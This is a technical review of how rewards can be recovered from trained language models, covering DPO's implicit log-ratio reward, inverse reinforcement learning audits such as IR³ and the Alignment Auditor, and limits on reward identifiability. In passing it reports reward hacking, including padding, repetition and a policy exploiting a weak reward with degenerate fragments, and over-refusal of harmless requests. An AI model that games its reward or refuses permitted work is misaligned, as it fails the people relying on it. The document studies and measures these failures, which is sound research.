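The last requirement is that training reached the optimum, which often doesn't happen with reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews positively, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. At every level of divergence from the reference, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO, even when PPO optimized that score directly. Both methods optimize the same objective, so the PPO policies must not have reached the optimum.

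DPO's derivation treats the policy as an arbitrary function. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) prove that the inversion from policy to reward no longer strictly holds under constraints such as early stopping or weight decay. Developers can't simply train to convergence instead, because some public datasets, as Hu and colleagues note, have just two responses and one label per prompt. With a single label, the data show one response always being preferred. Since −log σ(gap) keeps falling as the reward gap between the responses grows, no finite reward minimizes the loss on that pair. The size of the extracted reward then depends partly on when the developer stopped training.

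A limited policy class can even reverse the ranking of responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO finds the reward closest to the true one among those the policy can express, using a distance that depends on how often each pair appears in the data. In the paper's example, three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, with θ = 0 as the reference. It can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's.

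If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ until βθ is about 1, which fits those comparisons. The extracted rewards are then roughly 1, −1 and 0, so the second response, which is the best, ranks last. The trained policy's average true reward also falls below the reference policy's. This happens even with unlimited, noise-free data. Real models have billions of parameters but vastly more possible responses, so Gopalan and colleagues expect that in most cases the policy cannot express the true reward.

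### Testing the log ratio as a judge

A model trained with DPO also provides a reward model, with no separate training. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this reward model. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the gap between two log ratios to choose training pairs. It also argues that the log ratio stays consistent with the policy during training, whereas explicit reward models perform worse when the data change.

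Researchers can test that directly by taking pairs of responses that the model never saw in training and counting how often the preferred one gets the higher reward. Guessing scores 50%. Rafailov and colleagues had tested DPO only as a way to generate text. Their DPO model, trained on Reddit posts, wrote summaries of news articles that GPT-4 preferred to the reference summaries 36% of the time, compared with 26% for PPO. They left open how DPO generalizes compared with learning an explicit reward.

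Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, ran a systematic comparison of the two kinds of judge. They trained both on the same preference data, starting from the same language models (Gemma at 2 and 7 billion parameters and Mistral at 7 billion), and tested them in five settings where the test data differed from the training data:

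| Training data | Shifted test data | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | five other preference datasets | prompts and responses |
| Arena (chat) | five other preference datasets | prompts and responses |
| HH-RLHF (helpfulness and harmlessness) | five other preference datasets | prompts and responses |
| UltraFeedback | responses from two Llama 3 models | responses only |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles | prompts |

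The explicit model won 52% of the comparisons on held-out data from the training distribution and over 90% on shifted data. Over 35 experiments, the log ratio's accuracy was lower by only 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

The log ratio also did worse than an explicit reward model when its labels were used for further training. Lin and colleagues took a DPO-trained Gemma 2B model and trained it for two more rounds, with a reward model labelling its new responses. Before the extra rounds, its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on a set of instructions was 10.09%. It rose to 11.13% when the log ratio provided the labels and to 13.86% when an explicit model did. This was a single small model, but the result counts against the idea that the log ratio is immune to distribution shift.

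*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), a newer benchmark, gives similar evidence. It has four responses to each task in different styles, and prompts that each make one of the styles the right choice, so a reward model must change its ranking when the prompt changes. With the same 8-billion-parameter backbone, Tulu 3, an explicit reward model chose correctly in 62.68% of pairs and the DPO log ratio in 55.38%. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, so the test may not reflect what real users ask for, but a score so close to the 50% expected by chance means that the log ratio barely responded to the stated preference.

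### Why wording matters so much

An explicit reward model and a log ratio can share the same language model, data and loss, and differ only in how they compute the reward. The explicit model applies a linear layer to the network's internal representation of the whole response, while the log ratio is computed from the probabilities of individual tokens. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigate why this small difference could matter.

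They trained both kinds on six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. One set of runs used 2,000 chat comparisons from UltraFeedback, and the other used 1,000 math comparisons from RewardMATH. For the tests, GPT-4.1 paraphrased the UltraFeedback responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The accuracies below are averages over the six models.

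| Training data | Test data | Explicit model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat, unchanged | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| Chat | Chat, in French | 0.645 | 0.616 |
| Chat | Chat, in Spanish | 0.662 | 0.612 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 0.513 | 0.737 |
| Chat | Mathematics (RewardMATH) | 0.594 | 0.593 |
| Chat | Code | 0.754 | 0.830 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics, same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
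| Mathematics | Mathematics (RewardBench) | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Code | 0.604 | 0.740 |

The log ratio did worse than the explicit reward model whenever the meaning stayed similar and the wording changed. In the most extreme case, the log ratio from a model trained on one set of mathematics comparisons did no better than guessing on another set, while the explicit model was nearly perfect. When the subject changed, the log ratio often did as well or better, most clearly on code. Razin and colleagues leave open why it sometimes generalizes better across subjects.

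In a smaller test, four models were asked whether they agreed with various statements and trained to favour agreement. The preferred answers had wordings such as "In my view, the answer is yes". Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On new phrasings of agreement and disagreement, explicit reward models still ranked every pair correctly, but the log ratio's accuracy dropped to about 0.02. This is far below chance, so the log ratio was systematically rewarding disagreement.

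The explanation is that a training step changes the rewards of other responses differently for an explicit reward model and for the log ratio. In an explicit model with fixed internal representations, a response gains reward if its representation is more similar to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Responses with the same meaning tend to have similar representations, so paraphrases of the preferred response tend to gain reward too. With the log ratio, the change depends on which tokens a response shares with the training pair. Next-token probabilities add up to one, so making "yes" more likely takes probability away from "certainly" in the same position. A paraphrase of the preferred response can therefore lose reward.

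Razin and colleagues prove that, for single-token responses, the log ratio's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at exactly 0.5 no matter how long training lasts. The proof also assumes fixed representations, but they trained all parameters in their experiments.

They also ruled out some other explanations, since the gap remained after removing the reference policy from the log ratio and after giving the explicit model access to the representations of intermediate tokens. A third kind of judge asks the language model whether a response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It scored 0.714 on unchanged chat data and averaged 0.666 across the paraphrases and translations, much closer to the explicit model than to the log ratio. Language models can therefore express good judgements through token probabilities, and the problem comes from using the probability of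 the response itself as the judgement.

Lin and colleagues found the two kinds of reward model equal on data like the training set, but Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than 10 points on chat. A likely reason is that Razin and colleagues fit their models more closely to the training data. They made five passes over a small dataset, while Lin and colleagues trained the log ratio for two passes. Razin and colleagues' models ranked over 99% of the training pairs correctly, so they may have memorized wording.

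### Judging without being able to produce

An older explanation for the log ratio's weakness is that the same policy must both judge answers and generate them. An explicit reward model only has to recognize a good answer, but raising a response's log-ratio reward also means raising the policy's probability of producing it. Checking a proof is usually easier than finding one, so on hard tasks a policy that can't produce good answers should also be a poor judge of them. Lin and colleagues mention this conjecture as a possible reason for their results.

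Razin and colleagues show that a policy's log ratio can rank responses correctly even if the policy rarely produces a correct one. The log ratio compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference policy, so it doesn't measure how likely the response is. They prove that the log ratio can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one even if the policy's chance of producing a correct answer is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference policy's. With β = 1 and δ = 2, that factor is about 7.4. If the reference policy finds a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained policy's log ratio could rank every correct answer above every incorrect one while the policy finds a correct answer only about once in 135 million attempts.

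The proof shows that such a policy exists but not that training would find it, so they tried a task where producing answers is much harder than checking them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is quick, but no fast general method for finding one is known. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid one, and tested it on 200 more. Using the log ratio to pick the valid route gave an accuracy of 0.993, slightly higher than the explicit model's 0.980. The same policy never produced a valid route itself for any of the training or test networks.

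A policy can judge responses it can't produce, so its dual role as generator and judge doesn't explain the gap in judging accuracy. Razin and colleagues allow that the dual role may still help explain why DPO sometimes produces worse generators than RLHF.

Anyone with access to the Pythia model's probabilities could recover a reward that identifies Hamiltonian cycles almost perfectly, but estimating the same ratio from only the model's sampled routes would leave no valid route to learn from.

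## Inverse reinforcement learning on the outputs of trained models

Computing a log ratio requires both models' probabilities for a response. When researchers have only text samples, they can estimate the ratio by training a reward model to tell the two models' responses apart. They give the same prompts to a model as it was before and after some stage of training, then train the reward model to score the later model's responses higher. The training labels record only which model wrote each response, not what any person preferred.

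### Telling two models apart

For a prompt x, suppose we draw one response y₁ from the trained policy π and another, y₂, from the reference policy π_ref. We then fit a reward r by minimizing the pairwise logistic loss

−E[log σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))]

To find the best possible r, imagine that someone shuffles a pair of responses, a and b, and asks which came from the trained policy. The chance that the trained policy wrote a and the reference policy wrote b is proportional to π(a|x) · π_ref(b|x). For the opposite assignment it is proportional to π(b|x) · π_ref(a|x). The logarithm of the odds is therefore

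log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) − log(π(b|x)/π_ref(b|x))

The loss is lowest when the predicted log-odds, r(x,a) − r(x,b), equal the true ones. This holds for every pair only if r(x,y) = log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + c(x), where c(x) depends only on the prompt. This is the log-ratio reward from DPO divided by β, but a separate network estimates it from samples. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves the same result for a set containing one response from the trained model and K from the reference model. Setting K to 1 gives the loss above.

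In the earlier example, responses A, B and C had reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and trained probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If a shuffled pair contains A and C, the odds that C came from the trained policy are 0.5 × 0.5 to 0.2 × 0.2, or 6.25 to 1. The logarithm of 6.25 is 1.83, which is the gap between the log-ratio rewards of A and C at β = 1.

Even a perfect reward would pick out the trained policy's response in only about 70% of all pairs here, counting ties as half, because the two policies overlap so much. So an accuracy of 70% or 80% on such pairs is hard to interpret without knowing how much the policies differ.

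Samples contain no information about β, so working from them loses the scale of the original reward. Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. If the trained model gives a certain kind of response once in a million times, 50,000 samples have only about a 5% chance of containing one. For responses that neither model produced, the reward is the network's extrapolation, which makes over-optimization more likely.

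### Maximum-margin rewards from detoxified models

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues used a different loss in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024). They trained two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. To extract a reward, they froze the base model and added one linear layer that converts its internal representation of a text into a score. They trained this layer to score non-toxic outputs above toxic ones. If x is the non-toxic output's score minus the toxic output's score, the basic loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when it is negative, so a wrong ranking raises the loss twice as much as a correct ranking with the same gap lowers it.

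The log ratio does not minimize this loss. For a pair in isolation, widening the gap between the two scores always lowers the loss if the odds that the higher-scoring response came from the trained policy are better than 2 to 1. If the odds are between even and 2 to 1, the best gap is zero. A maximum-margin reward can rank responses correctly, but the scale of its rewards depends on other choices, such as how the weights are limited or when training stops.

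The main experiment used a training pool of 1,500 labelled comments from the Jigsaw toxicity dataset, half of them toxic. Joselowitz and colleagues describe these as perfect demonstrations, with the non-toxic comments standing in for the outputs of a well-trained model. The extracted rewards classified toxic text with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. This procedure is close to training an ordinary toxicity classifier on the model's features, so the accuracy is weak evidence that a reward can be recovered from a model's behaviour.

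In the error analysis, the smaller model's reward recognized 99.2% of the non-toxic test comments but only half of the toxic ones, which is about 75% accuracy on a balanced test set.

A second version used demonstrations from an RLHF run that had barely changed the model. The smaller model's reward then averaged about 406 for toxic comments and 407 for non-toxic ones, and its accuracy was 50%. The density-ratio argument predicts this, because the outputs of two nearly identical policies are almost indistinguishable.

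Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the extracted rewards. The table gives the probability of toxic output on RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts that tend to provoke it.

| Model | Before RLHF | Original RLHF | Extracted reward, good case | Extracted reward, poor case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% | 16.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% | 23.6% |

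The extracted reward worked as well as the original for the 70M model. The 410M result provides little evidence, because the original training had lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points, which left little effect to reproduce.

Using a separate network doesn't remove the sensitivity to wording that affects the DPO log ratio. Under the 410M reward, a polite paragraph about deleting a Wikipedia article scored 18.28 and a paraphrase of it scored 7.75. The original reward scored them 5.21 and 5.28.

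Many different rewards fit the same data. Joselowitz and colleagues saved the reward model after each of 60 passes through the training data, and eight of the saved versions performed similarly well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.80. Some of the eight gave toxic text large negative scores, while others mostly gave non-toxic text large positive ones. The researchers regard this variety as useful because a developer could choose among the rewards or average them. But taking the lowest of several such scores would be a sensible form of pessimism only if they were first put on a common scale, because otherwise the reward with the largest negative numbers would mostly determine the result.

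Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), an overlapping group, tried to reduce this ambiguity in a follow-up, *Learning from Failures*. They find pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or almost ties, then train a second reward component on them with a stricter loss. They use both maximum-margin and logistic losses, and report that RLHF with their rewards reduces toxicity nearly as well as RLHF with the true reward. They also prove that requiring a minimum gap M on the difficult pairs shrinks the set of possible rewards.

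The proof seems less useful than it sounds. The difficult pairs come from the same dataset, and the reward is linear in its weights, so if a reward already ranks a pair correctly, multiplying all its weights by a large enough number meets the margin without changing how it ranks any two responses. Under the logistic loss, a near tie can also be correct, because training may have changed the probabilities of both responses by the same factor. Forcing a gap would then move the estimate away from the log ratio.

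### The Alignment Auditor

In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. Their main experiments again concern toxicity, and use Pythia, SmolLM and Llama models with 70 million to 8 billion parameters. They trained each model by PPO with a divergence penalty, using a toxicity classifier as the reward, and collected continuations of about 20 tokens from the model before and after training.

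The reward for a response y is θ · φ(y). Here φ(y) is the average of the language model's hidden states over the response, which stays fixed, and θ is a list of weights, one for each feature. Each weight starts with a Gaussian distribution centred on zero. For a pair of responses, the probability that the trained model's response y₁ ranks above the untrained model's response y₂ is

σ(α · θ · (φ(y₁) − φ(y₂)))

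where α is a fixed constant. This is the pairwise logistic model again, so with plenty of data the method finds the best approximation to the log ratio that is linear in the chosen features.

Bayes' rule then gives a posterior distribution over θ, but it has no simple formula. Bou and colleagues approximate it with a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between weights. They also split the data into five equal rounds and use the posterior from each round as the starting distribution for the next.

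They measure the width of the posterior by the log-determinant of its covariance matrix. Without correlations, this is the sum of the logarithms of the variances, so a lower number means a narrower distribution. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell in every round. They also compared the five-round procedure with a single round of inference:

| Measure (Llama-3.2-1B) | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
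| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUROC on single texts | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Uncertainty due to the reward weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |

AUROC is the chance that a random non-toxic text gets a higher score than a random toxic one. The five-round posterior was much narrower and scored single texts somewhat better, but it was no better at distinguishing the two models' outputs.

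With the five-round method, moving to the 8-billion-parameter Llama raised the AUROC to 0.916 and the accuracy on pairs to 0.773. On a second task, helpfulness, the larger model raised the accuracy on pairs only from 0.725 to 0.729.

The posterior also gives a variance for the reward of each response. Bou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.989 between this variance and a response's distance from the training data. They take this as confirmation that the method reliably flags inputs where the inferred reward can't be trusted.

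A correlation that high mostly follows from the model's form. If σᵢ² is the variance of weight i, the variance of the reward is the sum of σᵢ² · φᵢ(y)² over all features. Bou and colleagues standardized the features on the training data, so φᵢ(y)² is the squared distance from the average training response along feature i, and the reward variance is a weighted distance from the training data. Their distance measure also adjusts for correlations between features, so the match isn't exact, but it would be close even if the rewards were wrong.

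The variance was still useful for spotting unusual inputs. When Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts, the variance separated the outputs for altered and unaltered prompts with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88, compared with about 0.63 to 0.71 for the mean reward and about 0.55 to 0.58 for the toxicity classifier alone.

In the most informative experiment, Bou and colleagues took Llama-3.2-1B as it was before detoxification and trained it by PPO on the reward extracted in each of the five rounds. The model learned to exploit the round-1 reward, producing fragments such as "Edit. And" instead of sentences. Training was unstable, and the final toxicity was worse than with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds 2 to 5, the model wrote fluent text and became less toxic at about the same rate as a model trained on the original classifier.

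This result shows that a reward estimated from too little data can look reasonable and still fail under optimization. It doesn't test pessimism, because the policies maximized the posterior mean. A lower bound would have been easy to compute by subtracting a multiple of the reward's standard deviation from the mean. If the degenerate fragments were far from the training data, this penalty might have discouraged them even in round 1. Comparing the two objectives on the round-1 posterior would test this and take little compute.

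### What a narrower posterior means

Bou and colleagues interpret the falling log-determinant as evidence of less ambiguity about what the model is optimizing. But the log-determinant sums small changes across many weights. Llama-3.2-1B has 2,048-dimensional hidden states, so if each dimension is a feature, the drop from −196 to −897 is about 0.34 per weight, which means the typical standard deviation falls by about 16%. The totals also can't be compared directly across model sizes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama has a lower total, at −1,285, but it has 4,096 dimensions, so its posterior is wider per weight than the smaller model's.

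It is also unclear why five rounds give a narrower posterior than one. With exact Bayesian updating, splitting the same data into batches does not change the final posterior. If both procedures used the same pairs, the difference comes from the approximation or the extra optimization steps, since the five-round version runs 3,000 steps in each round. If the single round used fewer pairs, the difference may reflect the amount of data. Either way, the posterior could narrow without the method ruling out rewards that fit the behaviour equally well.

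Leaving out correlations makes this problem worse. Suppose two features, swearing and hostility, always appear together in the training pairs. The data then determine only the sum of their weights. A reward that penalizes only swearing fits as well as one that penalizes only hostility, but they score a politely worded threat differently.

Suppose each of the two weights starts with a variance of 1, and the data add 99 units of precision (inverse variance) to their sum. In the exact posterior, each weight has a variance of about 0.50. The closest Gaussian without correlations gives each weight a variance of 0.01. The log-determinant of its covariance falls as data accumulate, even though we still can't tell from the data which of the two features matters. A lower bound on the reward based on the 0.01 variance would barely penalize a polite threat, which is where the penalty is most needed.

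The posterior also covers only linear rewards. With unlimited data, it concentrates on the best linear reward, so its variance goes to zero even if no linear reward is accurate and the error remains. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for two common estimators, one based on maximum entropy and one on rankings. It considers several imperfect demonstrators, each with a known limit on how far it falls short of the optimum. The paper constructs datasets that narrow the possible rewards almost exactly to those that make the best behaviour optimal. On the same datasets, the reward chosen by either estimator still makes that behaviour suboptimal by at least a fixed amount.

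The same caution applies to posteriors over more interpretable rewards. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked language models what a speaker would say about, for example, a friend's disappointing cake. They fitted an existing model of human politeness to the answers. In this model, a speaker balances being informative, being kind and appearing to have a certain mix of those two aims, and the posterior is over the weights on these aims.

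Across eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method, the weights shifted most in the first quarter of preference training. The base model seemed to matter more than the feedback data or the method. On held-out answers from commercial models, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, against 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are a fairly weak baseline, and the posterior covers only the aims included in the politeness model.

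### Contrastive recovery in IR³

Beigi and colleagues tested the density-ratio approach more directly, with a nonlinear reward network and larger language models. They trained Llama-2-7B separately on five existing reward models. For each prompt, they drew one response from the trained model and four from the original, then trained a 98-million-parameter network to identify the trained model's response. They used no information about the training reward in the extraction, so they could check the result against it afterwards.

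They also trained the original model again, this time on the extracted reward with the same PPO settings. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of the model trained on the true reward, so a 50% win rate means that neither model was better.

| Training reward | Rank correlation with extracted reward | Accuracy on pairs | Win rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 48.5% |
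| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 45.8% |

The introduction to *IR³* describes these results as correlations of at least 0.89 and win rates within 2% of 50%. The detailed results are a bit weaker but still strong, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 and win rates as low as 45.8%. The retrained models also scored within 0.6 points of the originals on each test of general knowledge and mathematics.

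Raising the number of training pairs from 5,000 to 50,000 increased the rank correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, but neither using 100,000 pairs nor doubling the network to 210 million parameters increased it further. The remaining error is therefore probably not sampling error. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the limit is the information in the two models' behaviour. PPO may also have stopped short of the soft-optimal policy, and the unknown constant c(x) may lower correlations measured across different prompts.

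Beigi and colleagues also ran DPO on the same kind of data, with the trained model's responses as the preferred ones. DPO reproduced the trained model slightly better than the contrastive method did, with a win rate of 49.6% compared with 48.1%. Simply imitating the trained model's responses reached 38.5%. The density-ratio argument explains DPO's result. If the original model is the reference and β = 1, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss on unlimited data is the trained model itself. DPO therefore copies the trained policy, while the contrastive method produces a separate reward that researchers can analyze.

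The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break the reward network's internal activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Because the network's last layer is linear, the total reward is approximately a sum of contributions from these features. They then looked for features that contributed unusually large amounts to the reward on examples of known reward hacking, where a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In an experiment on models that had learned to write needlessly long answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition, padding and unnecessary caveats.

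Subtracting these features' contributions and retraining reduced several kinds of reward hacking. In the experiment on excessive caution, refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while appropriate refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%. The method penalizes an extracted reward for known faults rather than for uncertainty. It needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hacking it targets, so it is unlikely to catch problems nobody has anticipated.

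### Unknown rewards and longer tasks

In the toxicity studies and in *IR³*, the researchers chose the training reward themselves. This let them check their results, but it also made recovery easier, because they knew which prompts would bring out the change in behaviour, had the exact model from before training, and could choose features suited to the task. An auditor of an unfamiliar model may have none of these. Joselowitz and colleagues advise auditors of closed models to choose prompts that capture the property of interest, but this requires knowing which property to look for.

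These studies also used single responses, so the model never had to deal with the effects of its earlier actions. Current systems often work as agents over many steps, and research in 2026 has begun to apply inverse reinforcement learning to them, but mostly for other purposes. For example, *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (Yang, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that diagnose computer system failures. Its method simplifies the agents' runs into a small set of states and actions, learns a reward from rankings of the runs, and uses the resulting policy to improve the agents' prompts. A language model can act as the judge that ranks the runs. The reward therefore reflects what the judge considers a good run, not what the agent was pursuing. Another method, *rePIRL* (2026), learns a reward for each token from an expert model's reasoning and uses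 it to train other models.

The closest 2026 work to an audit of a multi-step agent is a small experiment in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang et al., 2026). In the experiment, gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a 9 × 9 grid. Okcu, Wang and colleagues inferred a value for each state from 3,194 decisions in 200 runs, assuming that the probability of a move is proportional to exp(β · g(s′)), where g(s′) is the value of the state the move leads to. Because g is a state value, getting a reward for each step would need a further subtraction, as in inverse soft-Q learning.

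The inferred values predicted 45.2% of held-out moves when the agent reasoned before acting and 29.2% when it had to act immediately, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves. The same method recovered much more structure from an optimal planner's moves, so the method's limitations don't fully explain the weak result. Okcu and colleagues say they recovered an inferred preference structure, not the model's true value function.

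Their other experiments suggest why an agent's values are hard to infer from its moves. When they gave the agent reasoning text from a different decision, it usually favoured the move that went with that reasoning, with an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made in the current situation. The agent's choice therefore depends on its reasoning as well as on the grid, and a reward defined only on grid positions leaves out the reasoning.

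*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that behaviour can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only if the agent pursues its goal optimally and generalizes perfectly to new environments, and the observer can design those environments. These conditions are unlikely to hold for language model agents, so the study looks for goals in the model's internal representations instead. In three cases, the study's agent walked into a wall even though, when asked, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. An inverse reinforcement learning method that uses only the moves would treat these mistakes as evidence of what the agent values.

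## What behaviour leaves undetermined about the reward

The experiments so far inferred rewards from limited samples, and often from models that act imperfectly. Even without these problems, an observer who knows how the environment works and the exact probability of every action in every state can't work out the reward, because many different rewards produce exactly the same policy. Researchers call this partial identifiability. It matters for pessimism because a safe lower bound has to hold for every reward that fits the behaviour.

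### The feasible reward set

The feasible reward set contains every reward function under which the observed behaviour is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) describes it as all the objectives that the expert may be optimizing. Its size depends on what "optimal" means. If the expert simply maximizes return, a reward of zero everywhere always belongs to the set, because it makes every policy equally good. For episodes of fixed length without discounting, *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the whole set with one formula:

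r(s,a) = V(s) − E[V(s′)] − A(s,a)

V can be any function of states. A(s,a) is zero for actions the expert takes and any non-negative number for the others. We can therefore rule out rewards that make the avoided actions better than the ones the expert takes, but we can't tell from the behaviour how much worse they are, if at all.

Soft optimality is a stronger assumption, and it gives more information, because the probability of an action depends on how good it is. The feasible rewards are then

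r(s,a) = β · log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + V(s) − γ · E[V(s′)]

Watson and colleagues used this formula with V as the soft value function. But someone who sees only the policy doesn't know V. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states a version of the formula that allows any V, and each V gives exactly one reward.

Behaviour therefore leaves one number in the reward undetermined for each state. The cleaning robot has four rewards to infer, but two probabilities, one for each state, fully describe its policy, so two numbers remain free. A perfect fit also isn't evidence that the robot has a goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for some reward.

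### Potential shaping

For a language model that writes a single response, nothing follows it, so the formula reduces to the log ratio plus V(x). V(x) is a free constant for each prompt, and it cancels in the DPO loss. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) explains that this constant is free because a soft-optimal policy depends only on differences between actions in the same state.

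Over several steps, this freedom is potential shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) writes it as adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward of every step, where Φ(s) is a potential chosen for each state and is zero for states that end the episode. An agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses it on leaving. In the discounted return, these changes cancel along any path, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent's actions don't affect.

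Suppose that in state A, action 1 earns 0 and leads to B, while action 2 earns 1 and leads to C. Leaving B or C earns 0 and ends the episode. There is no discounting. We give B a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0.

| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 1 in A | 0 | 5 |
| Action 2 in A | 1 | 1 |
| Leaving B | 0 | −5 |
| Leaving C | 0 | 0 |
| Total after action 1 | 0 | 0 |
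| Total after action 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total after action 1, destinations swapped | 0 | 5 |
| Total after action 2, destinations swapped | 1 | −4 |

With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, an agent picks action 2 about 73% of the time under either reward, so no amount of behaviour in this environment can distinguish them. If the destinations are swapped, so that action 1 leads to C and action 2 leads to B, the agent still picks action 2 73% of the time under the true reward, but picks action 1 more than 99.9% of the time under the shaped reward. This is because the shaped reward adds 5 to action 1 for reaching B and subtracts 5 on leaving B. After the swap, action 1 still earns the extra 5, but the agent avoids the later subtraction because it no longer passes through B.

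The error comes from attaching the 5 to the action. If the shaped reward depended on the next state, and we recalculated the potentials for the new destinations, the totals would be 0 and 1 again. But the agent never went from A to C by action 1 in the original environment, so its behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for that step. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when rewards can depend on the next state, a reward that fits the original environment perfectly can take any value in the new environment on the actions whose outcomes have changed. This is true even if the observer knows the full Q-function in the original environment.

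Watching the agent in both environments would solve the problem here. The gap between the two log ratios in A equals the reward gap between the actions plus the difference in value between their destinations. Swapping the destinations in the second environment reverses the sign of the value difference, so averaging the gaps from the two environments leaves only the reward gap. The true reward gives a gap of 1 in both environments. The shaped reward would give 1 in the first and −9 in the second, which the agent's behaviour in the second would contradict. Skalse and colleagues also suggest combining data from several environments to reduce ambiguity.

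### Scale, constants and unvisited states

An observer who doesn't know β can't recover the overall scale of the rewards either, as in the earlier examples with different temperatures. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of models of how people choose routes and activities, makes the same point about the scale of the random noise in people's choices. If the expert is a plain maximizer, multiplying the rewards by any positive number leaves its behaviour optimal. Kim and colleagues fix the scale by requiring the rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1.

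Adding a constant to the reward at every step has no effect on behaviour in an endless task. With γ = 0.9, for example, a bonus of 0.5 per step is equivalent to giving every state a potential of −5. If the agent can end the episode, however, the final state must have a potential of 0, so the equivalence fails and the bonus encourages the agent to delay ending it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* therefore treats constant shifts as harmless only when the length of the episode is fixed or otherwise controlled.

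Behaviour also leaves the reward undetermined in states that the agent never reaches. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, in a fixed environment, behaviour determines a reward only up to potential shaping and changes to the reward in states that the optimal policy has zero probability of reaching. A soft-optimal policy sometimes tries every action, so with unlimited data the only such states are those that no policy could reach. A policy that only maximizes reward may avoid many reachable states, and its behaviour gives an upper limit on the reward there but no lower limit. If it never opens a door, the reward behind the door could be −10 or −10 million, but it can't be high enough to make opening the door worthwhile.

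Some definitions of the feasible set depend on the expert's action in every state, including states the expert never visits. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024) shows that this is a poor target for learning from recorded data, because a reward is certain to belong to the set only if it makes all actions equally good wherever the expert's action is unknown.

### What other data can settle

Behaviour is one of several kinds of data that people use to learn rewards. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind would leave open if there were an unlimited supply and the assumed model of how it arises were exactly right. Some of their main results are:

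| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| Q-function | how an action's expected reward splits between its possible next states |
| Soft-optimal policy, with β known | the same, plus potential shaping |
| Runs sampled from that policy | the same, plus rewards for unreachable steps |
| All optimal actions in every state | any change that keeps the same actions optimal in that environment |
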